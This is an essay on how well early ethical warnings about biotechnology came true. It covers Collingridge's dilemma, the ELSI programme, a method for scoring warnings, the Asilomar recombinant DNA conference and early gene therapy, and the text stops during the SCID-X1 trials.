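# How well did early ethical warnings about biotechnology and neurotechnology predict the problems that came?

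## What anticipatory ethics is and how its warnings can be scored

Anticipatory ethics tries to identify a technology's ethical problems before the technology is in wide use, while people can still influence how it develops. Since the 1970s, much of this work has dealt with biotechnology (the engineering of living cells and their genes) and, later, neurotechnology (devices and methods that record or change brain activity). Biologists, philosophers, lawyers and government commissions have published warnings about recombinant DNA, gene therapy, edited embryos, stem cells, brain electrodes, mind reading and, most recently, brain tissue grown in a dish. Some of these technologies have been in clinics for decades, long enough to check which warnings about them were right.

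In the United States, the official effort started slowly. In the late 1960s, amid talk of in vitro fertilisation and rumours of human cloning, Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on whether the government needed a formal body to deal with new technologies from the life sciences. The House of Representatives did not respond. As Brian and Cook-Deegan recount in *What's the Use?* (2017), the first national bioethics commission came only in 1974, in reaction to the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. That commission's rules for research on human subjects are still the basis of American practice. It largely handed its one study of emerging technologies to a contractor, and Brian and Cook-Deegan call the 568-page result "barely coherent". They count nine federal bioethics committees in all, and find no agreed criteria for evaluating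 them.

### Why judge a technology early

The standard argument for starting early comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at once, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

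His example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered its design and use, but they had no way to foresee air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Now the harms are well known, but the car is hard to change because other technologies have come to depend on it and would have to change too. People also come to depend on a technology, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with an interest in keeping it form around it.

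Collingridge thought prediction hopeless and advised people to make decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep several technical options open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on "responsible innovation" constantly quote his dilemma but engage much less with this advice.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) raises an objection that seems right. Flexibility costs money, and to decide how much to spend on it, a developer needs at least a rough prediction of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have budgeted for monitoring it. Croy responds that people are never completely ignorant of what a technology will do, or completely too late to change it. Much about the electric car was foreseeable in 1990, because by then people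 had eighty years of experience with the petrol car. On this view, foresight comes in degrees, and how much people have about a given kind of technology is an empirical question.

### The genome programme and Brey's method

The best-funded attempt at such foresight is the programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) that started in 1990 as part of the Human Genome Project. James Watson, the project's first head at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had announced at a press conference in October 1988 that part of its budget would pay for research on its effects on society. According to the *ELSI Planning and Evaluation History* of the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that runs the programme, the aim its working group listed first was "to anticipate and address the implications" of mapping and sequencing the genome. The group singled out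 fairness in the use of genetic information, privacy, and the effect on individuals of learning about their own genes.

*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that ELSI grants made up 3% of the NIH genome budget at first and 5% from 1991, and that Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. Spending rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023; the 2023 figure comes from NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). Europe followed in 1994 with a programme called ELSA, based partly on the American model, according to *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014).

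Not everyone believed in the stated purpose. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the working group and resigned in protest in 1996, reported that Watson said he had wanted a group that "would talk and talk and never get anything done". Reviewers asked in 1996 how NIH should organise the programme, in 2000 what the grants had covered, and in 2005 how to bring the research closer to genome science and to policy. The latest review covers more than 600 projects over 35 years and sorts them by topic, population and approach, according to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026). Judging by these descriptions, no reviewer compared the worries of 1990 with what later happened.

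A general method came from the Dutch philosopher Philip Brey. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, starts from the problem that ethicists do not know which devices and uses a young technology will lead to. They can play safe and discuss only what will be true of it however it develops. Nuclear power was always going to produce radioactive waste, for instance, and people knew that from the start. Brey calls this the generic approach and finds it reliable but thin, since most ethical trouble comes from particular products and uses. So he prefers to forecast those products and uses, and then to examine the forecasts for ethical problems. He calls the result anticipatory technology ethics, and it works on three levels:

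- **Technology:** the whole family of techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. Here an ethicist asks about problems that come with nearly any use, or about dangers so grave that they put the whole enterprise in doubt, as the bomb did.
- **Artifact:** the things people build with the techniques, such as reactors, bombs and smoke detectors.
- **Application:** a particular use of an artifact in a particular setting, such as a power plant whose builders ignore the neighbours' concerns about pollution and noise.

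Brey would ask engineers about the technology level. He would draw on existing forecasts, expert surveys and round tables for artifacts and applications, and if those give too little, ethicists should run their own futures studies. The ethical work then starts with an identification stage, in which the ethicist checks each forecast product against a list of values. For example, privacy is defined as the right to control access to information about oneself, so the ethicist asks whether a future brain scanner would leave people that control. In the evaluation stage, the ethicist judges how important each issue is, how it conflicts with others, and how likely it is to become significant in society. Brey refers to likelihood at every step but gives no scale for it.

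### Nobody had checked the forecasts

Brey argues that forecasting is better than the generic approach "to the extent that forecasts can be reliable". *What is anticipatory ethics about?*, a blog post from HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, points out that neither Brey nor the later reviews evaluate the performance of any forecasting method. It also offers the untested opinion that the methods do no better than chance, with no figures to support it.

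Published assessments of anticipatory ethics methods give little evidence of whether the methods' forecasts came true. Brey criticises a rival method, ETICA, for collecting predictions from government papers and journals without checking how their writers had arrived at them. This is a test of procedure, and a forecaster can follow a good procedure and still be wrong. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, review six methods and mark them on cost, participation, secrecy and scope. They state that ethicists forecast small local changes in morals more reliably than large ones, arguing that small changes involve fewer unknowns, but they give no count of past forecasts to support this. Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies*, include a framework's effectiveness and how to measure it among their eight criteria. However, they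 treat the adoption of ethical impact assessment into a European pre-standard as support for its effectiveness. Adoption shows that people use a method, but it is little evidence that the problems they list with it occur.

In a 2017 chapter Brey is franker about the record. Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, concedes that foresight analyses "have often been completely off", and adds that they tend to do better over one to five years than over thirty. He also offers a defence: most foresight analysts no longer claim to predict the future, only to describe plausible futures. If so, is it unfair to score them? It would be, if the descriptions stayed in the seminar room. But Brey's own model arguments run from "may lead to" a bad application to "therefore strong regulation" may be necessary, and whoever argues for a rule in that way needs the harm to be more than conceivable. (Critics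 who call such work speculative ethics have a further objection, that it feeds hype, which Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* traces from nanotechnology to AI.)

### A scheme for scoring warnings

To score a warning fairly, one first has to record six things: who gave it, when, what harm they expected, by what mechanism, over what period, and how likely they thought it was. The mechanism and the period matter most because they make the warning testable. "Genetic testing threatens privacy" fits almost any future, but a warning that insurers will buy test results from clinics and raise premiums within ten years can turn out false.

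Only prominent warnings count as foresight. A warning is prominent if, before the event, it appeared in a major report, a leading journal or several independent publications.

To illustrate the verdicts, suppose that in 1980 a national commission warned that the wires of a new brain implant would let infections into the skull within ten years.

| Verdict | Definition | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
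| Hit | A prominent warning whose harm came about, roughly by the mechanism described | Infections along the wires are common by 1988 |
| False alarm | A prominent warning whose harm did not come about within the period the warning implied, with no sign that the warning prevented it | There are no infections, and nobody had changed the wires or the surgery |
| Miss | A serious problem that came without a prominent warning | The battery overheats and burns patients, and nobody had written about batteries |
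| Timing error | A warning of a real problem that placed it much too early or much too late | The infections come, but in 2010, as the wires age |
| Different route | A warned-of harm that arrived through another technology or another actor than the warning described | The infections come from a rival device that untrained surgeons fit |
| Averted harm | A harm that probably failed to appear because the warning changed what people did | The maker reads the report and seals the wires, and infections stay rare |
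| Undecided | A warning that nobody can score yet, because the technology or the evidence is not there | Only a dozen people have the implant |

Words like "roughly", "much" and "serious" leave plenty of room for judgement. Two careful people could disagree over whether infections in 1993 count as a hit or a timing error, but the six entries at least let them see where they disagree.

The next step is to count, which requires two figures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that commissions and journals publish ten prominent warnings about a technology, and four come true. Over the same years eight serious problems arise, including the four that were correctly predicted. The share of warnings that came true, which statisticians call precision, is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The share of problems that someone foresaw, which they call recall, is 4 out of 8, or 50%.

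Either figure is easy to inflate on its own. A commission that published a hundred warnings might foresee all eight problems and score 100% on problems foreseen, even though only 8% of its warnings came true. If it published only one safe warning, it could score 100% on warnings that came true but miss seven of the eight problems. The two figures are also useful to different people. A legislator considering a new warning wants to know how often such warnings come true, while a patient who relies on ethicists to spot problems wants to know how many they miss. No one can calculate overall accuracy, because that would require counting the harms that no one predicted and that never happened.

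The six warnings that did not come true need a second look before anyone calls them false alarms. If two of them described harms that were averted, and those count as correct foresight, then six of the ten warnings were good. The two averted harms also join the list of problems, so six of the ten problems were foreseen. Reclassifying just these two cases raises both figures to 60%.

### How a count can mislead

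Dolan and colleagues write that ELSI scholars have produced thousands of articles, books and other materials, so a reader can find a prediction of nearly any problem somewhere among them. Broad checklists make a match even easier to find. Brey's covers health, psychological harm, the environment, freedom, autonomy, dignity, privacy, property, justice and well-being, and it is hard to think of a technological disaster that would fall outside all of them. *Embedding ethics in synthetic life research* describes a typical exercise, in which experts on a programme to create synthetic life identified 12 ethical issues through repeated rounds of questions. A list of issues becomes a set of forecasts only when someone specifies how and when each problem would arise.

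Under the prominence rule, the scheme records a miss even if a lone author foresaw the problem in an obscure journal. This is harsh on that author, but the rule exists because anticipatory ethics aims to influence how technology develops, and a warning that few people read could hardly have done so.

A warning that prevented harm can look the same as one that was wrong, because in both cases the harm doesn't occur. In 1990 the ELSI programme put fairness in insurance and employment first among its research topics. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which Dolan and colleagues count among ELSI's policy results. Suppose that few American employers discriminate on genetic grounds today. The law may have stopped them, or they may never have had much interest in their workers' genes, in which case the warning was a false alarm. Evidence from outside the law's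 reach, such as discrimination before it passed or in places and kinds of insurance it does not cover, could help show which explanation is right. Because "averted harm" is also the most flattering verdict an ethicist can receive, it should require evidence that someone changed a design, a protocol or a rule because of the warning.

Chance also makes warnings hard to score. Suppose an ethicist gives ten independent warnings, each of a harm with a 5% probability, and has every probability exactly right. The chance that none of the harms occurs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so an accurate forecaster would more likely than not appear to have raised ten false alarms. A single non-event is very weak evidence against a warning, since it had a 95% chance of happening even if the warning was right. The chance of seeing no harms at all falls below 5% only after 59 such warnings. This calculation assumes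 that the warnings are independent, but warnings about the same technology rarely are. If the technology stalls, none of its predicted harms occurs, and ten non-events then provide little more information than one.

If the ethicist had given each harm a 50% chance, the probability that none of the ten would happen would have been about one in a thousand, so their absence would have been strong evidence against the forecasts. We therefore can't judge the warnings by the outcomes alone; we also need the probabilities the ethicist assigned beforehand. A false alarm is not necessarily a mistake, because a 5% chance of a catastrophe is worth a warning even though no catastrophe will follow in nineteen cases out of twenty.

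Where forecasters do write down probabilities, a standard tool exists. The Brier score takes each forecast probability *p*, subtracts the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares the difference and averages over all forecasts, so that lower is better:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A warning that gives a harm a 5% probability gets a Brier penalty of 0.0025 if the harm doesn't occur and 0.9025 if it does. But ethicists rarely give probabilities. Brey's model warnings in the 2017 chapter use "is likely to" and "may". Floridi and Strait found no recorded case of anyone forecasting a technology's ethical outcomes with a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as probabilities. The lack of probabilities is partly deliberate. In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) revise Brey's method to put uncertainty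 ahead of likelihood, because they think this opens up a wider discussion of values. That may well be good for discussion, but nobody can compute a Brier score from "may", so most warnings have to be scored by a count of verdicts instead.

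## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference of 1975

Recombinant DNA is a molecule made by cutting and joining DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that takes up the molecule copies it each time it divides and may also make the protein that the foreign gene encodes. Companies now produce insulin this way.

The alarm over recombinant DNA began in the summer of 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a planned experiment during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She wanted to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals, to a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) and grow the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the course's teacher, Robert Pollack, immediately objected that the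 new bacteria might make people ill. Pollack also telephoned Berg, who was annoyed but talked to colleagues and shelved the experiment.

At that time few laboratories had the skill to do such work. At the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the two chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to warn it of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". The Academy set up a committee under Berg.

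In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

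The moratorium gave them time to organise a conference, which met at Asilomar on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. On the last evening, lawyers frightened the scientists by discussing who would be liable if someone fell ill. The organisers had meant to avoid a vote because they expected to lose. When the biologist Sydney Brenner insisted on one, no more than five or six people voted against any part of their draft. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, voted no and later complained that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak.

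The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most experiments go ahead under one of four levels of containment. At the lowest level, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. Riskier experiments also required bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Mertz's experiment would have needed the third level and weakened bacteria. Three kinds of work stayed off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

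NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants, but it soon began to relax them. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), NIH lowered the physical containment requirements in January 1980 for some work with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of all studies. Today most cloning in K-12 is exempt from the guidelines unless the DNA comes from pathogens in the two highest risk groups, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic* (2026).

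### What the scientists feared

The best-known fear was an epidemic of cancer spread by gut bacteria that carried tumour genes. Scientists also worried about *E. coli* that made botulinum toxin, microbes that no antibiotic could kill, new plant diseases and harmful immune reactions.

Some of the scenarios were elaborate. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, suggested that gut bacteria that acquired genes for digesting cellulose might eat the roughage that keeps the bowel healthy, and that bowel disease, including cancer, might increase. The scientist who wanted to do the experiment replied that the same bacteria could let hungry people live on plants they could not otherwise digest. Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, saw a minute chance that moving nitrogen-fixing genes into species that lack them would upset the chemical cycles that life depends on. That chance seemed to him more significant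 than a few thousand extra cancer deaths.

Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, thought laboratory workers risked infection but the public was in no danger. He argued in September 1974 that bacteria in nature pick up foreign DNA all the time, so if the new combinations had any advantage, they would already be widespread.

These warnings specified a mechanism better than most did, but nobody attached probabilities to them. Berg said decades later that the committee's members had privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk".

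### Grace's evaluation

Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) is the most careful attempt to judge these predictions. She wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wanted to know how closely the case resembled preparations for risks from AI. Grace drew on histories of the controversy and interviewed Berg, his co-organiser David Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church. MIRI published her conclusions with a note that no one had independently checked them.

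Grace found that the dangers were close to non-existent. In 2004 Berg wrote that hundreds of millions of experiments had been done with no documented hazard to public health. Accidents are still possible in principle. Church told Grace about researchers who added an immune-system gene to mousepox virus, expecting to weaken it, and made it deadlier. But an accidental epidemic would require a laboratory to make a dangerous organism and let it out, and the organism to survive in the wild. Church considered this very unlikely.

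Grace found that scientists disagreed about whether it was reasonable to be afraid in 1975. Berg said he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but were right to be cautious, given that they had no data. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter and soon changed his mind, considered the whole exercise a mistake. Many of Berg's colleagues said they should have known better, since cells and microbes constantly take up foreign DNA. Davis had made this argument before the conference, but Grace writes that it was not yet established knowledge. She found no strong evidence that the world had been close to danger, and no argument for safety that should have settled the question at the time. She tentatively sides with the majority, who thought the risk was worth acting on.

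The organisers achieved most of their immediate goals. The moratorium held, the conference reached agreement, NIH adopted its recommendations, and biologists developed weakened bacteria. Grace reports that companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and more rigorously than most universities did. Yi notes, for example, that a UCSF group broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

Grace concludes that the precautions would have worked "somewhat" if the danger had been real. One limitation was that the weakened bacteria could survive outside the lab. Biologists had deleted a gene that the bacteria needed to make an essential nutrient, so that they would starve once nobody supplied it. But ordinary *E. coli* in guts and sewers make that nutrient and release it when they break open. When Church and his colleagues tested weakened strains in the presence of broken-up wild bacteria,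 the weakened strains survived.

Even good containment may achieve little against the most dangerous organisms. Grace imagines that something escapes about once a month and that strict procedures halve the rate. This halves the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, the procedures delay the disaster by only about a month.

She also asks what the scientists would have done if the evidence had looked worse. They could have moved experiments into stricter categories, and they had shown they could pause their work. She is less sure that they would have shut down a large part of their own field. Many wanted above all to avoid government regulation, and some believed that nobody should ever restrict science. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his own worries if the experiment had been his.

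The clearest benefit was better general laboratory safety. The new techniques had attracted biochemists who pipetted liquids by mouth and poured gallons of bacterial culture down the drain, which horrified colleagues used to handling pathogens. The guidelines forced the biochemists to learn safer habits, which also protected them against natural germs. Grace could not tell whether anyone had planned on this wider benefit.

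### What the organisers left off the agenda

At the opening session, Baltimore announced that the conference would not discuss the genetic engineering of humans or the use of gene splicing in weapons. He said that the questions of value and politics raised by human genetic engineering would confuse the technical discussion. Berg told Grace that the scientists felt they had no control over germ warfare and little useful to say about it. Baltimore later said that they had also believed, "somewhat naively", that everyone would keep to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (quoted in Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*).

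The historian Sheldon Krimsky also complained, in his 1982 history of the controversy, that the conference considered only the experiments its participants wanted to do, an approach that "takes no cognizance of commercial ventures" or of misuse outside universities. This is a little unfair, because the organisers postponed large-scale production of anything harmful and warned that "serious problems may arise" in industry, medicine and agriculture, though they said nothing about money.

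All three topics turned out to matter. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. Soviet scientists used recombinant DNA in the programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. It is less clear how much the technique added to the danger. Baltimore thinks natural pathogens still make more promising weapons, because they have already been tested in nature. He also suspects that worry about engineered germs drew attention away from natural ones.

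Commercialization began even sooner, when Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Berg learned of it shortly before the conference and kept quiet, since the news would have made the scientists' self-regulation look like a way to get rich. The patent eventually earned about $255 million, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which also describes how researchers stopped talking openly about their work for fear that competitors would beat them to a discovery. Human genetic engineering took longer to reach patients, and longer still to reach embryos.

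These developments were foreseeable. In 1969 Peter Lobban, another Stanford graduate student, proposed using recombinant genes to manufacture human hormones. Mertz had taken a course at MIT in which biologist Ethan Signer discussed therapeutic, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation. At Asilomar, the working group on plasmids wrote that military applications held "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards" and called for a treaty to ban them. The organisers knew about weapons and human engineering but chose to leave them off the agenda. Berg and Baltimore both say this is a large part of why the conference could reach any agreement.

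The same choice limited how far ahead the participants looked. Grace searched for any sign that they had prepared for risks fifteen or more years away and found none. Baltimore told her that they spent little time even on dangers five years off, because they had enough to do with what was already possible. Berg remembered some talk of the long term, but only about benefits such as better crops. Every class of precaution in the final statement seems to have covered at least some experiments that laboratories could already do. Asilomar is therefore a poor test of how well anyone can foresee problems decades ahead, though it does test how well experts judge the hazards of imminent experiments.

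### False alarm or insurance

Precautions can be justified even if the warning behind them turns out to be a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1975 there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people, and that the precautions halved that chance. They would have saved 50 lives on average. That benefit has to be weighed against the harm caused by delay, including to patients who wait longer for new drugs.

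Nobody in 1975 could have known the real numbers, and Grace's doubts about containment mean the precautions may have cut the risk by much less than half. But they delayed research fairly little. The full moratorium lasted about seven months, though Watson complained that his own experiments had to wait a couple of years. The organisers expected to be proved too cautious, and recommended starting with strict standards that could change as evidence came in. NIH has since revised its guidelines nearly thirty times. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are quick and easy to correct. The decision seems better described as insurance, though the precautions might not have protected people if the danger had been real.

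That defence covers the safety rules, but many critics object to who wrote them. About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos told them people remember the original conference in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of good science, or as an elite's attempt to escape regulation. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that such self-regulation protects scientists in the short run but ultimately breeds distrust. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the 2025 meeting, thought self-regulation had been appropriate in 1975, when very few people did this kind of research, but told a reporter that researchers alone should no longer decide (*50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*,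 Michigan Public, 2025).

This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme. The participants produced 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of those attending, and one of them condemned such weapons (Rice University, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*). But Cobb, who was there, noticed new gaps. Nobody debated human genetic engineering or experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though the organisers had wanted to discuss the virus experiments.

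### The score

| Harm | Who warned of it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning produces cancer-causing, drug-resistant or otherwise dangerous bacteria that spread | Berg's committee, 1974 | False alarm |
| Cloned toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens cause disease | Berg's committee, 1974; the conference, 1975 | Undecided |
| Governments use gene splicing to make weapons | The plasmid working group, 1975 | Hit, narrowly |
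| Patents and commercial rivalry make biologists secretive | No prominent warning | Miss |

The first verdict is not "averted harm" because the epidemics did not come even after the rules were relaxed. NIH exempted most ordinary cloning, and laboratories went on to do it on an enormous scale. Containment was also never as good as it looked, because the weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed. Neither argument applies to toxin genes and the most dangerous pathogens. Laboratories have always handled those under special precautions, which may be why no disaster followed.

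The hit is narrow because the warning was in a working paper and the organisers left it out of their final statement. The warning counts as prominent only because the organisers attached the group's papers to their official report and other scientists were voicing the same fear. The hit covers only the making of weapons, not any epidemic they caused. The miss is the mildest of the four results because secrecy slows science, which is less harmful than causing cancer.

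## Gene therapy and gene editing in patients

The organisers of Asilomar kept human genetic engineering off their agenda in 1975. Five years later Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried it on two patients with an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy. He took some of their bone marrow, mixed it with DNA for haemoglobin and put it back. His university's review board had refused permission because it wanted more animal tests. The treatment apparently neither helped nor hurt the patients. NIH took away some of Cline's grants. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, Cline replied that he knew of nobody else in the country with his mix of skills.

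### How a new gene gets into a cell

Gene therapy treats a disease by adding a working gene to a patient's cells or by changing a gene that is already there. A virus usually carries the new gene, because viruses multiply by getting their own genes into cells. Researchers delete the genes the virus needs to multiply and put a human gene in their place. Once the virus enters a cell, the new gene reaches the nucleus, and the cell uses it to make the protein the patient lacks.

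A retrovirus inserts the gene into the cell's chromosomes, so all the cell's descendants carry it. This suits blood stem cells, which divide throughout life and which doctors can remove, treat and return. However, doctors cannot choose where a retrovirus inserts the gene. Adenoviruses, some of which cause colds, leave their DNA loose in the nucleus. The smaller adeno-associated virus (AAV) mostly does the same. Doctors usually put both types straight into the body, where the immune system may attack them.

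In 2012, researchers turned CRISPR into a tool that changes DNA at a place they choose. It combines a protein that cuts DNA, usually Cas9, with a short strand of RNA that matches about 20 letters of the target gene. The RNA pairs with those letters and Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA there. When the cell rejoins the ends, it often loses or adds a few letters, which disables the gene. If researchers also supply a DNA template, the cell sometimes copies it into the gap. A newer tool, the base editor, changes a single letter without cutting both strands.

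All the treatments described here are somatic, meaning they change body cells, such as blood or liver cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Changes to eggs, sperm or embryos can be inherited.

### Two kinds of warning

In June 1980, just after the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms, the heads of three national Protestant, Jewish and Catholic bodies published a letter about genetic engineering. They feared that people would use it to "correct" human minds and societies to fit their own vision. A government can ban a dangerous chemical, they wrote, but may be unable to recall a life form that reproduces. They also asked whether profit alone should decide how companies use and distribute such products, but they did not discuss the patients in experiments.

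Their letter led to *Splicing Life* (1982), a report by the President's Commission, a federal bioethics committee. The commissioners found nothing intrinsically wrong with gene splicing. They compared somatic therapy to an organ transplant and thought the usual rules for new treatments could handle it. They said heritable changes needed "especially close scrutiny".

Enhancement worried the commissioners because nobody can say exactly where treatment ends. If parents could raise their children's intelligence, they might come to see today's normal level as a defect. Employers might alter workers to withstand dangerous chemicals instead of removing the chemicals. But the commissioners thought nobody would be able to engineer traits such as kindness or aggression in the foreseeable future, because these traits depend on so many genes and so much on upbringing.

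In June 1983 a group of other religious leaders, from the presiding bishop of the Episcopal Church to the television preacher Jerry Falwell, asked scientists never to alter human heredity. Hilts (1983) reported in *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* that they argued there was "really no logical place to stop" once people began human genetic engineering. The activist Jeremy Rifkin had organised the appeal.

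The commissioners' ordinary medical concerns got less attention but were more specific. The commissioners warned that a new gene might make too much of its protein, or land in the middle of another gene and cause a worse defect than the one it was meant to correct. They noted that other scientists had criticised Cline's experiment, and quoted one geneticist who thought it had given the patients' families false hope. They also asked whether scientists with commercial ties would stay honest, and whether everyone would share fairly in the benefits.

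NIH assigned the review of gene therapy to its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which already oversaw the laboratory guidelines that followed Asilomar. In *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021) describe how a working group, which Walters chaired, wrote a list of questions for researchers called the "Points to Consider". Three members drafted a passage about heritable changes on 1 April 1985. The version NIH published that August included the statement that the RAC "will not, at present, entertain proposals for germ-line alterations", a policy that lasted until 2019.

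Most of the questions were practical. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that the first draft included questions about side effects, private funding, patents and the cost of the therapy compared with alternatives. A later draft included a question about whether researchers planned tests in primates before they treated people. A member of the working group told The New York Times (1985) that, as far as anyone knew, no group had completed any such tests.

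*Human Gene Therapy* (1984), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, was also reassuring, concluding that somatic therapy "does not pose new kinds of risks". By the mid-1980s, official opinion held that gene therapy would raise familiar problems in the near term and that the frightening ones were far off. This was largely correct, but the familiar problems turned out to be serious.

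### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, a disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood. Diet and drugs controlled his condition well, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. In 1999 he volunteered for an early safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He could expect little benefit but hoped to help others with the disease. On 13 September doctors infused about 38 trillion particles of an altered adenovirus into his liver. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

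*Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing* reports that nobody had told Gelsinger that earlier patients had suffered dangerous side effects, or that three monkeys had died after similar injections. The lead investigator, James Wilson, held shares in Genovo, a company that stood to profit from the research. *Legal liabilities in research* describes the family's lawsuit, which alleged that the university was also to receive a stake in Genovo, and that nobody had disclosed the extent of these interests to Gelsinger. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the claims. Gelsinger's father, Paul, later wrote: "All research subjects really want is to be able to trust the system" (quoted in *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust*).

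An ethical concern had also helped to put Gelsinger in the trial. The researchers had considered treating newborns with the fatal form of the disease, but the university's bioethicist, Arthur Caplan, advised that parents of a dying baby could not consent freely. They instead recruited adults whose disease was stable, who could consent but had far more to lose if the treatment harmed them.

The commissioners had asked whether professional virtue could survive "considerable financial temptations", but they were thinking of secrecy, neglected students and research skewed towards profit, and did not connect these temptations with a patient's safety. Their discussion of the dangers of gene therapy also did not mention that the immune system might attack the virus. Specialists learned of that danger later, and by the mid-1990s they had published reports of inflammation in animals and in a patient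 with cystic fibrosis.

When the RAC reviewed the Pennsylvania trial in December 1995, two reviewers objected that it was too risky for volunteers in stable health. The researchers agreed to infuse the virus into the bloodstream rather than directly into the liver. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later reversed this change, reasoning that the virus would reach the liver anyway, and nobody told the RAC. We can't know whether infusing the virus into the bloodstream would have saved Gelsinger.

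By then the committee was losing its power. In 1990, the RAC and a special subcommittee both reviewed every gene therapy experiment, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1996). In 1996, the FDA took sole charge of regulatory approval. The RAC had picked about 10% of recent proposals for public discussion, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1999) published a month before Gelsinger's treatment. Researchers often ignored the duties that remained. After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked for the records of other adenovirus trials and learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which researchers had reported only 39 promptly.

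Universities have since tightened their rules on financial conflicts of interest. Lead investigators must generally disclose their interests and may hold no more than $10,000 in a company whose product they study, according to *Members of the Same Club*.

### Inserted genes and cancer

The leukaemia cases occurred in the trials that gave gene therapy its first clear success. A faulty gene on the X chromosome leaves boys with SCID-X1 without a working immune system, and they usually die in infancy unless they get a transplant. From 1999 doctors in Paris, and soon afterwards in London, removed the boys' blood stem cells, used a retrovirus to add a working gene and returned the cells. Most of the 20 children treated gained an immune system that protected them.

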